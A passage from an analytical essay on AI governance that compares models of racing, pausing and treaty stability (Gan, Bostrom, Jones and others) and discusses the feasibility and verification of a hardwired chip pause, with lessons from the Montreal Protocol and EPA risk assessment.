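At first, copying provides 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so closing a six-month lead takes 12 months.

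The risk of a catastrophe caused by either country depends on who pauses, for how long, and how quickly AI would otherwise advance:

| Policy | Risk if full-speed development takes 18 months | Risk if it takes 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| Leader pauses alone for about 12 months, at the best time | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 26% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2% | 10% |

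In the 18-month case, a mutual pause of 12 months leaves a risk of 27%, only two percentage points lower than if the leader paused alone. A treaty is valuable mainly because it allows a longer pause, since the leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without letting the follower overtake it. A dispute about whether a rival would join therefore makes little difference to the risk if a government is considering only a 12-month pause, but it may decide what the government should do if a three-year pause is also an option.

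How soon the rival could catch up also becomes important. If better security halved the rate at which the follower copied the leader, the leader could pause alone for about 15 months, and the risk would be 18% instead of 29%. People who think rivals get most of their progress by copying will therefore expect security to do more to make a pause possible than people who think rivals rely on their own research.

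A domestic rule can even backfire when a rival is racing. The monthly ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own systems from 75% to 65%, but raises the combined risk from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most towards the end, so the follower catches up when both countries have very dangerous systems.

All these figures rest on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to prevent a catastrophe elsewhere. If the follower instead continues its development to the end, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a risk of 79% rather than 7%, even with the same estimates of how dangerous AI is and how productive safety research would be. An expert who expects the danger to continue after one country finishes has good reason to reject the lower figure, and may want a treaty that covers what happens after the pause.

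### How long a treaty would hold

A mutual pause may cut the risk a great deal and still fail because one country would gain by cheating. In Gan's model, a treaty can hold if:

temptation to cheat / time to respond ≤ gain from cooperating / cost of monitoring

The left side is the least monitoring that would deter cheating, and the right side is the most a country would pay for. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances in secret and its rival doesn't respond in time. The gain from cooperating is therefore 1.5, and the temptation to cheat is ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)), or 0.383. With a monitoring cost of 27, each country must have at least 6.9 months to respond to a secret advance.

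At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months to respond before a cheating follower could catch up. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret project launched later would go faster. The time to respond falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. It drops below 6.9 months in month 18.9, and from then on the countries would no longer find the treaty worth its monitoring cost, even though the gap between their AI systems has not changed.

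Halving the cost of monitoring extends the treaty to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the treaty from beginning. At the original monitoring cost, the treaty also cannot begin if the follower has as much computing power as the leader. Doubling the length of full-speed development from 18 to 36 months moves the treaty's last date only from month 18.9 to 19.1. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance should expect very different risks from a two-year pause, but they have little reason to disagree about how long this treaty would last.

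If governments think a race is very dangerous, a treaty can be harder to enforce at first. The payoffs above assume a 40% risk if both countries race and 10% if both pause. When Gan raises the risk from a race to 80%, the leader would at first rather stay paused than respond to cheating, because joining the race would probably end in disaster. Its threat to respond is therefore not credible. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, and the treaty can hold between months 6.1 and 10.4.

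If the risk from the leader's full-speed development is 25%, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain less from cooperating and the treaty lasts only until month 0.1. If the risk is 5%, with the same stakes and costs, a country would need more than 30 months to respond, so the treaty would never begin. A government that puts the risk at 5% would therefore not enter this treaty, while one that puts it very high might be unable to deter cheating.

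The model also treats a country as having lost its strategic position once a cheating rival's systems surpass its paused ones. In Gan's scenario, a leader that waited out the 36 months would still finish first. If finishing first is all that matters, cheating by the follower isn't a decisive threat, and the leader needs less protection than these dates suggest.

### When each state would choose to pause

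*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models when pausing would be in each of two states' own interest. It leaves out monitoring. If the winner of the race keeps control of its AI, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states suffer a loss of C. The chance of losing control is 15% for a winner that raced and zero for a winner that paused.

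A state should pause alongside a rival that is also pausing if:

C ≥ (W / risk) × (1 − e^(−B)) × rival's chance of winning − 1

It should pause even while its rival races if:

C ≥ (W × (1 − risk) / risk) × (e^B − 1) × rival's chance of winning − 1

The rival's chance of winning is its chance when both states make the same choice. B is the speed advantage from racing, equal to the risk divided by a measure of technological uncertainty. When that measure is 0.1, the states are equally capable, and the winner takes everything, the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. This gives three regions:

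- Below 1.6, both states race. The paper calls this "Preemption".
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause only if it expects the other to do so. This is "Trust".
- Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. This is "Safe Harmony".

A fourth region, "Subversion", appears when one state is clearly ahead. If the leader would have an 88% chance of winning, for costs between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other state races to catch up.

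The thresholds are for the cost of losing control, and the paper fixes the probability of losing control at 15%. The same formulas can be used with other probabilities. For equally capable states, the thresholds are about 2.9 and 5.2 when the probability is 5%, and just below 0 and about 73 when it is 50%.

Whether estimates of 5% and 50% lead to different choices therefore depends on C. If losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, a state that estimates 5% will race, while one that estimates 50% will pause if its rival does. If it is four times as bad, both will pause if they trust their rival to pause, so their disagreement doesn't affect what they do. If it is ten times as bad, the state that estimates 5% will pause whatever its rival does, while the one that estimates 50% will still pause only if its rival does.

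A greater danger makes a state less willing to pause alone because the model assumes that racers go faster when they accept more risk. At a risk of 50%, a racing rival is almost certain to win, so pausing alone does little to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous for reasons unrelated to cutting corners should not accept this result.

The paper argues that governments are coming to see losing control as more damaging, and cites open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes. These are good evidence of growing concern, but they don't show how much any government thinks it would lose from a catastrophe relative to what it would gain from winning the race.

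### The people who die while the world waits

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes a harm of delay that the other models leave out. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases and ageing that superintelligence might cure. The earlier hospital example compared a moratorium to a dangerous operation. Bostrom instead compares launching superintelligence to the operation, and going without it to a fatal illness.

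His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might have 1,400. Launching increases life expectancy if:

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

Launching superintelligence is worthwhile at any risk below about 97%, so experts who estimate 5% and 50% would both launch. This limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live with superintelligence. If they would live only 60 more years, the limit would be 33%, and those experts would disagree about whether to launch.

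Bostrom then allows the launch to wait while safety research reduces the risk. A simple version of this model uses his mortality figures and assumes that the risk falls by the same proportion every year. It is best to launch once the risk has fallen to:

(current death rate − death rate after launch) / (yearly rate at which the risk falls + current death rate)

The current death rate is 1/40 a year, and the later one is 1/1,400. The best delay depends on both the initial risk and the speed of safety progress:

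| Time for the risk to halve | Launch when the risk reaches | Delay if the risk starts at 5% | Delay if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.4% | 7 months | 3.9 years |
| 5 years | 14.8% | None | 8.8 years |
| 20 years | 40.7% | None | 5.9 years |
| 50 years | 62.5% | None | None |

The two experts agree when the only choice is to launch now or never, but they usually disagree when delay is an option. Two people who both put the initial risk at 50% can disagree just as sharply, since one who expects the risk to halve every five years would wait almost nine years, while one who expects halving to take fifty years would launch at once. Bostrom's own results have the same pattern, with the longest delays when safety progress is fairly slow but not negligible.

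The best delay is also usually longer if people care less about years of life in the distant future, and it is shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Bostrom concludes that in many cases it would be best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Gan's basic result is nearly the opposite, with the pause coming first. The difference depends partly on how much more people can learn about safety from a nearly finished system.

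In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive. In a note in the forum version, he warns readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and explains that he set aside the question of what would best reduce existential risk. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) takes humanity's point of view and finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble. Binder adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks.

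The gap between a few percent and 97% arises partly because the 97% applies only when the choice is now or never, while Binder's model lets humanity wait. The death rate in the formula also matters. Individuals face a death rate of 2.5% a year in Bostrom's model, but humanity as a whole is much less likely to die out in any given year. Suppose that the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1%, that a successful launch would remove it, and that AI risk halves every five years. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would then wait until AI risk had fallen to 0.7%. An expert who puts the risk at 5% today would wait 14 years, and one who puts it at 50% would wait 31 years, so neither would launch now. If the choice were now or never, both would launch, as in Bostrom's simplest model, because humanity would otherwise face the 0.1% risk every year for ever.

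Delay can also mean forgoing economic growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Charles Jones, 2024) models this trade-off. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner who wants to maximise total wellbeing chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. The choice depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If a second doubling of income improves people's lives much less than the first, the planner has little reason to keep risking extinction for more growth. If AI can also reduce deaths from ordinary causes, the planner should tolerate a much higher total risk of extinction.

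### Comparing and combining the models

| Model | Options | What the choice turns on | Is 5% against 50% decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan, *Risk Ceilings* | Full speed, pauses, fixed shares of computing power, or a cap on danger | How productive safety research is, and when the pause starts | Not for whether a pause reduces the risk, but it can be for whether the reduction is worth its cost |
| Gan, *Agreements* | Both race, the leader pauses alone, or both pause | How soon the follower catches up, what monitoring costs, and whether the first to finish ends the danger | It can be, because governments that see little risk will not pay for monitoring |
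| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Each state races or pauses | How bad losing control is compared with winning | Yes at some costs and no at others |
| Bostrom | Launch now, later or never | How long people would live, how fast the risk falls, and whose lives count | No for now or never, but usually yes if the launch can wait |
| Jones | How long to run an AI that speeds up growth | How quickly extra income loses value, and whether AI saves lives | It depends on how much total risk the planner will accept |

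A model's inputs are fairly easy to test, because anyone can change a number and see what happens. The treaty's last date of month 18.9 and Bostrom's 97% both come from changing inputs. Testing a model's form means rewriting its equations, and Gan does some of this by modeling safety research in ten ways. In some versions, knowledge becomes less useful as AI improves, and in others the danger continues after development ends. A pause with extra safety research lowers the risk in every version, by 21 to 68 points. The monthly ceiling's effect ranges from a 74-point fall in risk to a 24-point rise. The case for the pause therefore depends less on the model's form than the case for the ceiling does, although all ten versions assume that safety research has some effect.

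Each model also leaves out something that another includes. Gan does not count people who die during a pause, and Bostrom does not say what a particular pause would achieve. A rough combination uses Gan's 12-month pause at the usual level of safety research, together with Bostrom's life expectancies, and treats losing control as the death of everyone. The results are the average number of years that people alive today could expect to live:

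| Full-speed risk | No pause | 12-month pause, fitted productivity | 12-month pause, half that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,330 | 1,341 | 1,324 |
| 50% | 700 | 1,059 | 894 |

If safety research is as productive as Gan's fitted value implies, both experts should choose the pause, though the advantage is small for the one who estimates a 5% risk. If it is half as productive, that expert should oppose the pause, while the one who estimates 50% should still support it. A government using this combination could therefore start by studying how productive safety research is, because if it is productive enough, the government doesn't need to choose between the two risk estimates.

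## Deciding whether a pause or treaty counts as available

A government can choose a pause or a treaty only if it could carry one out, and people disagree about whether any government could. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed halting the training of new frontier models, and they think the halt could last about ten years. In November Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". If a moratorium is infeasible, it is no longer an option in the earlier example, and the disagreement between the 5% expert and the 50% expert again has no effect on which policy to choose.

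### What "feasible" means

In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith say that a state of affairs is feasible, roughly, if people could bring it about. They distinguish hard limits from soft ones. Logic and the laws of physics set hard limits, which rule out any option that breaks them. Law, cost, custom and public opinion set soft limits, which make an option harder to carry out but can sometimes be changed. A treaty that the US Senate would refuse to ratify faces a soft limit, because elections change the Senate.

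Soft limits make feasibility a matter of degree, and one way to measure it is by the chance of success if somebody tries. Chahboun's *The reasonability threshold in feasibility as ‘conditional probability’* describes an influential account on which an option is feasible if that chance is reasonable. The "if somebody tries" condition is important for a government deciding whether to try, because the government shouldn't count its own reluctance as an obstacle.

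Published figures often include the chance that governments never attempt a pause or treaty. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. Kokotajlo's 5% to 20% for Plan A is a similar forecast. Because both figures include the chance that no government tries, the chance of success for one that did could be much higher.

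Feasibility also depends on who is trying. A Chinese refusal is an obstacle for an American president who wants a joint pause, but it is a choice within the control of the two governments acting together. Suppose a joint pause would work 80% of the time if both governments wanted it, and there is a 25% chance that China wants it. The pause is then 80% feasible for the two governments together but only 20% feasible for the president.

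The chance of success needed to justify an attempt depends on how much effort the attempt takes and how much success would gain. In the earlier example, if the 50% expert is right, the moratorium lowers the expected loss by 102 compared with testing rules. Suppose a failed attempt leaves the testing rules in place, and the diplomacy and political effort of trying add 5 to the loss. The 50% expert should then favor an attempt whenever its chance of success is above 4.9%. At 2%, she would advise the government against it. The 5% expert would advise against it at any chance of success, because he doesn't want the moratorium, so their disagreement matters only if the chance is above 4.9%.

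A failed attempt might also do damage. If a collapsed moratorium did 50 units of harm, perhaps because rivals overtook the companies that had stopped, the 50% expert would want at least a one-in-three chance of success before trying. People who call a pause infeasible may mean that it would probably fail, or that failure would be dangerous. Better enforcement would address the first worry, and a safer way to end a failed pause would help with the second.

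### Whether anyone could enforce a pause

The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who worked on the October proposal for a "hardwired pause", explained it to Nautilus. Chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train new frontier models and instead produce inference-only chips, which can run finished models but restrict some of the operations that training needs. People could keep using today's AI, but nobody could use the new chips to build a much stronger system efficiently.

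The plan relies on a supply chain with very few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips, and it gets its mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Cheating would also require many chips. Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, took more than 100,000 for four to six months. Anyone who cheated would have to divert that many and persuade inspectors that the chips were being used for something else.

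In an article in Mint, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen conclude that such a pause is feasible and could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, training that takes 100,000 chips today would take about two chips in ten years. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause, since researchers need chips for their experiments, but a pause could not last ten years if efficiency kept improving at close to the recent rate.

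The draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, deals with this problem by restricting research as well as hardware. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit to train its R1 model, so the treaty would ban a repeat of that run. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing chips, track new ones and check how their owners used them. The treaty would also prohibit research that advanced AI towards superintelligence or made the limits harder to enforce.

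The draft's authors, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believed that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it immediately. Barnett cites estimates that by November 2026 a training run of 10^24 FLOP could match one that needed 3 to 60 times as much compute a year earlier. The authors expected gains like this to weaken the thresholds and allowed for the thresholds to be changed.

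Restrictions on research are harder to check than restrictions on chips. Inspectors could review the code that companies use for training and look for prohibited new methods. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that this covers only monitored chips, so it cannot rule out research in a secret data centre. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly, and notes that fairly few people can advance the frontier, so it would be hard to recruit many of them secretly. He also warns that restrictions on human researchers would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research.

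The hardwired pause has a gap at the start, because existing chips can train models and inference-only replacements would take time to produce. Fithian says the tools for verifying what existing chips are doing are still in development. Sceptics of a slowdown expect a determined state to defeat such tools, for example by faking a chip's workload or extracting its security keys. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, reply that people can do the checking. Inspectors from each country would work inside the other's AI companies, question employees, and have read-only access to the logs, messages and code.

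This would need no new invention, but it would create a political problem, because the American government would have to let Chinese inspectors read its leading companies' research records. Choussat and Khoja argue that states can already steal most of those secrets, and point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one, but might learn how to build a better model from a company's research logs.

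Some inference-only chips already exist. In August 2026 the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Taalas, a Canadian company whose chips each have one trained model permanently built in, according to Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*. Analysts doubted that many businesses would want them, because a chip loses its value when its model goes out of date. Models would go out of date much more slowly during a pause, which would make the chips a pause needs more attractive. But Taalas can revise a chip's model only before the chip leaves the factory, so if people found a dangerous fault in an approved model, owners might have to replace their chips.

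The treaty that Gan models breaks down after about 19 months because both countries keep adding computing power. The hardwired pause would also address this weakness, because halting production of training-capable chips would prevent much of that growth.

On this evidence, no hard limit rules out a long pause, though some parts of it are untested. Most of the people who argue that a pause is technically feasible also want one or helped design one, so reviews by engineers with no stake in the result would be valuable.

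### Whether governments would agree to one

Holliday says the October proposal covers only the case in which the United States and China would each want to pause if confident that the other was pausing too. It isn't a prediction that they will agree, and he thinks political willingness may be the hardest part. Amodei could therefore be right that a pause is infeasible for a government whose rivals refuse to join, while the hardwired pause remains feasible for two governments that want it.

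The political obstacles grow with the length of the pause. The simplest measure that AI Futures Project proposes for the United States is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. This would not need other countries' consent, but those who drafted the treaty estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. A ten-year pause would require nearly every country with many chips to take part or be pressured to stop.

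Opinions differ on how fixed these obstacles are. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, suggests that the world may already have lost the power to stop AI's advance, though not the power to govern it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. Holliday thinks it could change within months if cyberattacks began to cripple critical infrastructure.

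Political obstacles may be easier to reverse than technical ones. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how hard each would be to reverse. He classifies four as reversible, and three of those are political: the influence of AI companies, states' refusal to accept verification, and a lack of enforcement. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including continued efficiency gains and the development of a catastrophically dangerous model.

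A dangerous model would be hard to undo because training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once one existed, governments would have to watch small clusters all over the world. Deleting the model might not reassure anybody, since its owner could not easily prove that no copy had survived. The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, but they suggest that a government with no interest in a pause today may still have reason to preserve the technical means for one.

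### Whether a pause is worth having

Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable in the same sentence, but these are separate claims. Of his three reasons, only the concern about authoritarian states bears on feasibility, because it is about states evading a pause or refusing to join. His other two reasons, AI's benefits and the prospect of building it safely, would count against a pause even if every government honoured it.

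The treaty's drafters reach the opposite conclusion from a risk estimate much like Amodei's. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that regulators refuse to tolerate far smaller risks in industries such as nuclear power. They also report that Amodei has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10% to 25%. The figures don't match exactly, because extinction is a narrower event than the one he described. But a better risk estimate alone probably wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the drafters think nobody is on course to make superintelligence safe in time, while Amodei thinks careful developers can do it.

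The draft treaty's proponents acknowledge that it would give up useful AI capabilities, surrender the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information during inspections. These are drawbacks to weigh against the reduction in risk. An analyst who treats them as proof that the treaty is unavailable rules out an option that some people would have chosen after weighing both.

Fithian and his co-authors do not make this judgement in their article and leave policymakers to decide whether to pause. An expert body that writes assessments could do the same by reporting what enforcement would require and letting governments decide whether the result is worth it.

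### When a risk estimate changes the options

The method so far takes a list of options as given and identifies which disagreements affect the choice among them. But estimates of the risk also help determine which options are on the list. If enough officials came to believe that the risk was 50%, they might start negotiating a treaty that nobody will discuss today. A disagreement that seems not to matter may therefore be the reason the treaty is unavailable, and an analyst who tells both sides to stop arguing would help keep it unavailable.

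This is a serious objection to the claim that the option set determines which disagreements matter, and it can change the result of the earlier example. Suppose only testing rules are available now, and the government thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. Suppose also that convincing evidence for the 50% expert would give the moratorium a one-in-four chance of becoming available. The moratorium would then save 102, so finding out who is right is worth 0.5 × 0.25 × 102, or 12.75. The earlier calculation gave a value of zero because it held the options fixed whatever anyone learned.

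A claim that an option is infeasible can also make itself true. If officials believe that a moratorium has a 2% chance of success, the 50% expert would advise them not to try. If they don't try, nobody will find out whether the real chance was 20%. Treaties are especially vulnerable to this. In the model of two states in a race, each state would pause only if it expected the other to pause as well, and this held over a wide range of costs. An authoritative prediction that the other side will never agree could destroy the expectation that the treaty depends on.

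Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, made a related argument before slowdowns were a mainstream proposal. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she observes that people who fear a machine that could destroy humanity may try to build a safer one sooner. She thinks trying to prevent the dangerous machine from being built deserves at least as much consideration. According to Matuschak's notes on the essay, her central point is that the AI community had dismissed slowing down as impossible or not worth trying, without thinking about it enough to be so sure. Matuschak also contrasts the enormous ambition of people building AI with their modest ideas for slowing it.

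By July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. This shows that some of the obstacles to a slowdown that existed in 2022 could be removed, but not that higher risk estimates removed them. The momentum for a slowdown followed a summer of unsettling advances in AI capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A visible attack on computer systems may persuade more government officials than a new survey of experts would.

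The objection doesn't make every disagreement important. Experts who estimate 5% and 20% would both reject the moratorium if offered it, so settling their dispute wouldn't create support for it. Evidence about risk also can't remove a hard limit. And higher estimates can lead people to oppose a pause if they conclude that a rival would race ahead with something very dangerous.

Giving this feedback too much weight is also dangerous. If a high estimate makes a treaty more likely, people who want the treaty have a motive to exaggerate the risk, and its opponents have a motive to understate it. Experts can reduce this problem by giving conditional estimates and separately stating how likely an attempt to negotiate the treaty is to succeed.

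### How the options widened for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol, the agreement to protect the ozone layer, is a useful test because governments moved from partial cuts to a full phase-out within a few years. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments and industry spent the next decade arguing about how serious the damage would be and whether users could manage without the gases. The 1987 protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to stop using them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

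Edward Parson's history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), attributes much of the later tightening to assessments of substitutes, in which engineers from companies that used the gases found ways to give them up faster than negotiators had expected. Evidence of the danger was also growing. Scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and a panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere in 1988. We therefore can't tell from this case how far governments would have gone on either kind of evidence alone.

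This case does support the view that governments' options depend on what people learn. But much of what people learned was about the cost of a phase-out, so its opponents could change their minds without raising their estimates of the danger. The experts' dispute in the earlier example also ended without anyone having to raise their estimate, because the slowdown had few drawbacks.

DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when they seemed likely again. Companies had little reason to find out how cheaply they could replace CFCs until governments looked ready to limit them. If officials had insisted on proof that a complete phase-out was feasible before adopting any controls, they might have waited a long time.

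AI has no equally good substitute. A refrigerator with a different gas still keeps food cold, but an existing model on an inference-only chip can't do what a future model might. Someone who mainly wants to keep using today's AI might see themselves as losing fairly little under a hardwired pause, but Amodei, who hopes that future systems will cure major diseases, would still see a large loss.

### Paying to make an option available

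Governments can spend money to make a proposal feasible. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends this in a report on pacing AI development. Under its proposal, the government would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If companies passed a set threshold, the government would encourage them to move staff and computing power into safety work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. The report does not call for an immediate slowdown, and it warns that any decision to slow AI could delay economic growth and new medicines.

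A rule of this kind can win support from people who disagree about what AI will be able to do. Someone who thinks automated research will never reach the threshold expects the rule to impose almost no burden, while someone who expects companies to reach it soon sees the rule as protection. IFP suggests that concrete thresholds might help such people compromise.

The preparation IFP proposes includes a government-industry consortium to develop verification technology, a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify, and talks with China about verification measures. IFP also wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, at least $84 million a year. IFP chose measures that should cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous.

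In the earlier example, separate reviews of research and preparation could lead a government to reject both. Suppose that the government gives each expert an equal chance of being right and that testing rules are already available. The table shows its expected loss:

| Options available | Dispute about risk unresolved | Dispute resolved before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Testing rules only | 249.5 | 249.5 |
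| Testing rules and moratorium | 249.5 | 198.5 |

Resolving the dispute alone is worth nothing, as before. Making the moratorium available alone is also worth nothing, because the government's estimate of the risk is just below the switching point, so the government would not use the moratorium. Doing both is worth 51. A budget office that assessed the risk research and the verification programme separately would find no reason to fund either, even though the two together might be an excellent investment.

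Preparation rarely makes an option certain. If a programme raised the moratorium's chance of being available from 20% to 60%, and the government would learn which expert was right in time to use it, the programme would be worth 40% of 51, or 20.4. Delay reduces the value further. Doing both is worth 25 instead of 51 if the moratorium is the late, weaker one from the earlier plan to wait and then act, so a government that builds verification tools only after the evidence arrives may lose much of the benefit.

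The value also depends on what the government already believes. If it gives the 50% expert a nine-in-ten chance of being right, making the moratorium available is worth 79.5 even without further research, because the government would impose it immediately. If it gives that expert only a one-in-ten chance, research and preparation together are worth 10.2. So a government that strongly doubts the high estimate can still have reason to put modest resources into both.

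An available option can do harm if somebody misuses it. A later government might impose the moratorium even after evidence had shown that the 5% expert was right, which would add 123 to the expected loss. If having the moratorium ready made that mistake ten percentage points more likely, the expected loss would rise by 12.3 in the cases where the 5% expert was right, or by about 6 on average if each expert is equally likely to be right. IFP therefore asks governments to avoid creating a regulatory system that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. But it also worries that if serious harm occurred before anything was ready, frightened politicians might choose a crude measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

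Preparing for a pause can help a government that never imposes one. Barnett notes that slowing AI or steering it in a safer direction requires largely the same monitoring as halting it. Building that monitoring may therefore make all three options available.

### Testing a disagreement against two sets of options

An analyst should check whether the sides in a disagreement would choose different options from those available today, and then from a wider set that includes options people could make available. If they would choose the same option today but different ones from the wider set, their dispute doesn't need to delay the current decision, but it may be worth resolving before the next one.

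The wider set should leave out anything that breaks a hard limit, or that nobody has described well enough for experts to estimate its effects. It should include an option with a low chance of success if at least one side would think an attempt worth its cost. In the earlier example, with an attempt that costs 5 and does no damage if it fails, that means any chance above 4.9%. The set should also include cheaper versions of the same policy, since they can change the result again:

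| Experts' estimates | No new policy or testing rules | Moratorium added | Moratorium and slowdown added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |
| 5% and 20% | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| 5% and 50% | Agree | Disagree | Agree |

The slowdown would satisfy both the experts who put the risk at 5% and those who put it at 50%, so the government should first find out whether it could work. If the wider set of options contained only the moratorium, research on the risk would seem more useful than it is.

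The same test applies to the proposals of 2026. Two members of Congress who put the risk at 5% and 50% might both vote today for a 60-day wait before companies use a new model in AI research. They may disagree if the wider set of options includes a ten-year hardwired pause. But they can pass the 60-day wait without settling that disagreement, and use the time to find out whether the verification tools work, whether China would accept inspectors, and how quickly training is becoming more efficient.

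## How environmental, medical and climate assessments state their options

To test a disagreement against two sets of options, someone must first list the options in each. For decades, people who assess chemicals, airports, medicines and climate policy have worked under written rules for making such lists. The rules differ in who makes the list, and assessors in each field have made mistakes that people assessing AI risk could repeat.

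### Listing options before assessing the risk

In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published a guide to risk assessment known as the Red Book. It separated risk assessment, the scientific work of estimating a danger, from risk management, the choice of what to do about it, to stop officials from pressing scientists for convenient figures. Some readers concluded that assessors should not even know which decision their work was for.

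By the 2000s, assessments at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had become very slow. According to the National Academies, the agency had been assessing trichloroethylene, a solvent linked to cancer, since the 1980s and did not expect to finish until 2010. EPA asked for advice, and the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, responded with *Science and Decisions* (2009). An agency that sees a sign of possible harm, such as a suspicious cluster of disease, usually starts by asking how likely and how serious the harm is. The report recommended first asking what the agency could do about the harm, and how a risk assessment could help it compare the options.

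The work then has three phases. In the first, officials, scientists and the people affected list the options, usually including "no intervention". In the second, assessors estimate the risk under existing conditions and under each option, then check whether their results are good enough to tell the options apart. If they aren't, the assessors go back and plan again. Assessors can use this check to decide when to stop, much as they could use a switching point. In the third phase, officials choose among the options.

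The council illustrated the method with an imaginary power station in a poor neighbourhood that already has similar sources of pollution. In a conventional assessment, the company calculates whether the station would push the risk past a legal threshold, such as one in a million for the most exposed person. Residents then dispute details such as how the company modelled the spread of pollution, and nobody asks whether those details could change the decision.

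Under the council's method, the regulator would first identify what the station is for, perhaps meeting peak electricity demand. Everyone involved would then list ways to do that, including saving energy, storing electricity and building a different kind of station elsewhere. Assessors would compare the options on cost, health, fairness and the chance of blackouts, including blackouts that might follow from building nothing.

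Another of its examples is methylene chloride, a solvent that causes cancer in rodents. If a regulator limits only the amount in outdoor air, a factory can comply by releasing more indoors, where workers breathe it, or by switching to another solvent that may be more toxic. A regulator who asks how to strip paint from aircraft safely might instead consider a non-toxic abrasive. A limit on the computing power used to train AI could have a similar weakness if companies found other ways to make their models more capable.

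The council also warned against averaging two incompatible theories into one "best estimate". Suppose a chemical poses a serious risk under one theory and none under another. An assessor could multiply the serious risk by the chance that the first theory is right and report the result. The council preferred that assessors report both possibilities, with their probabilities and the best option under each.

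In the AI example, the government chooses testing rules because its average estimate is 27.5%. An assessment that reported only that average would hide that one expert would choose the moratorium, and that finding out who is right could change the decision.

### Who controls the list

Anyone who controls the list of options can steer the result. The National Research Council acknowledged this, but noted that officials could already do so quietly by asking assessors to study a single option chosen in advance. It proposed that EPA respond in writing to every option that anyone suggests, either by estimating its effects or by explaining why another option is plainly better. In the AI example, an agency could dismiss the moratorium in one sentence once the slowdown was available, because the slowdown removed as much risk at a lower cost. The council also wanted independent reviewers to examine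 some of EPA's decisions every year.

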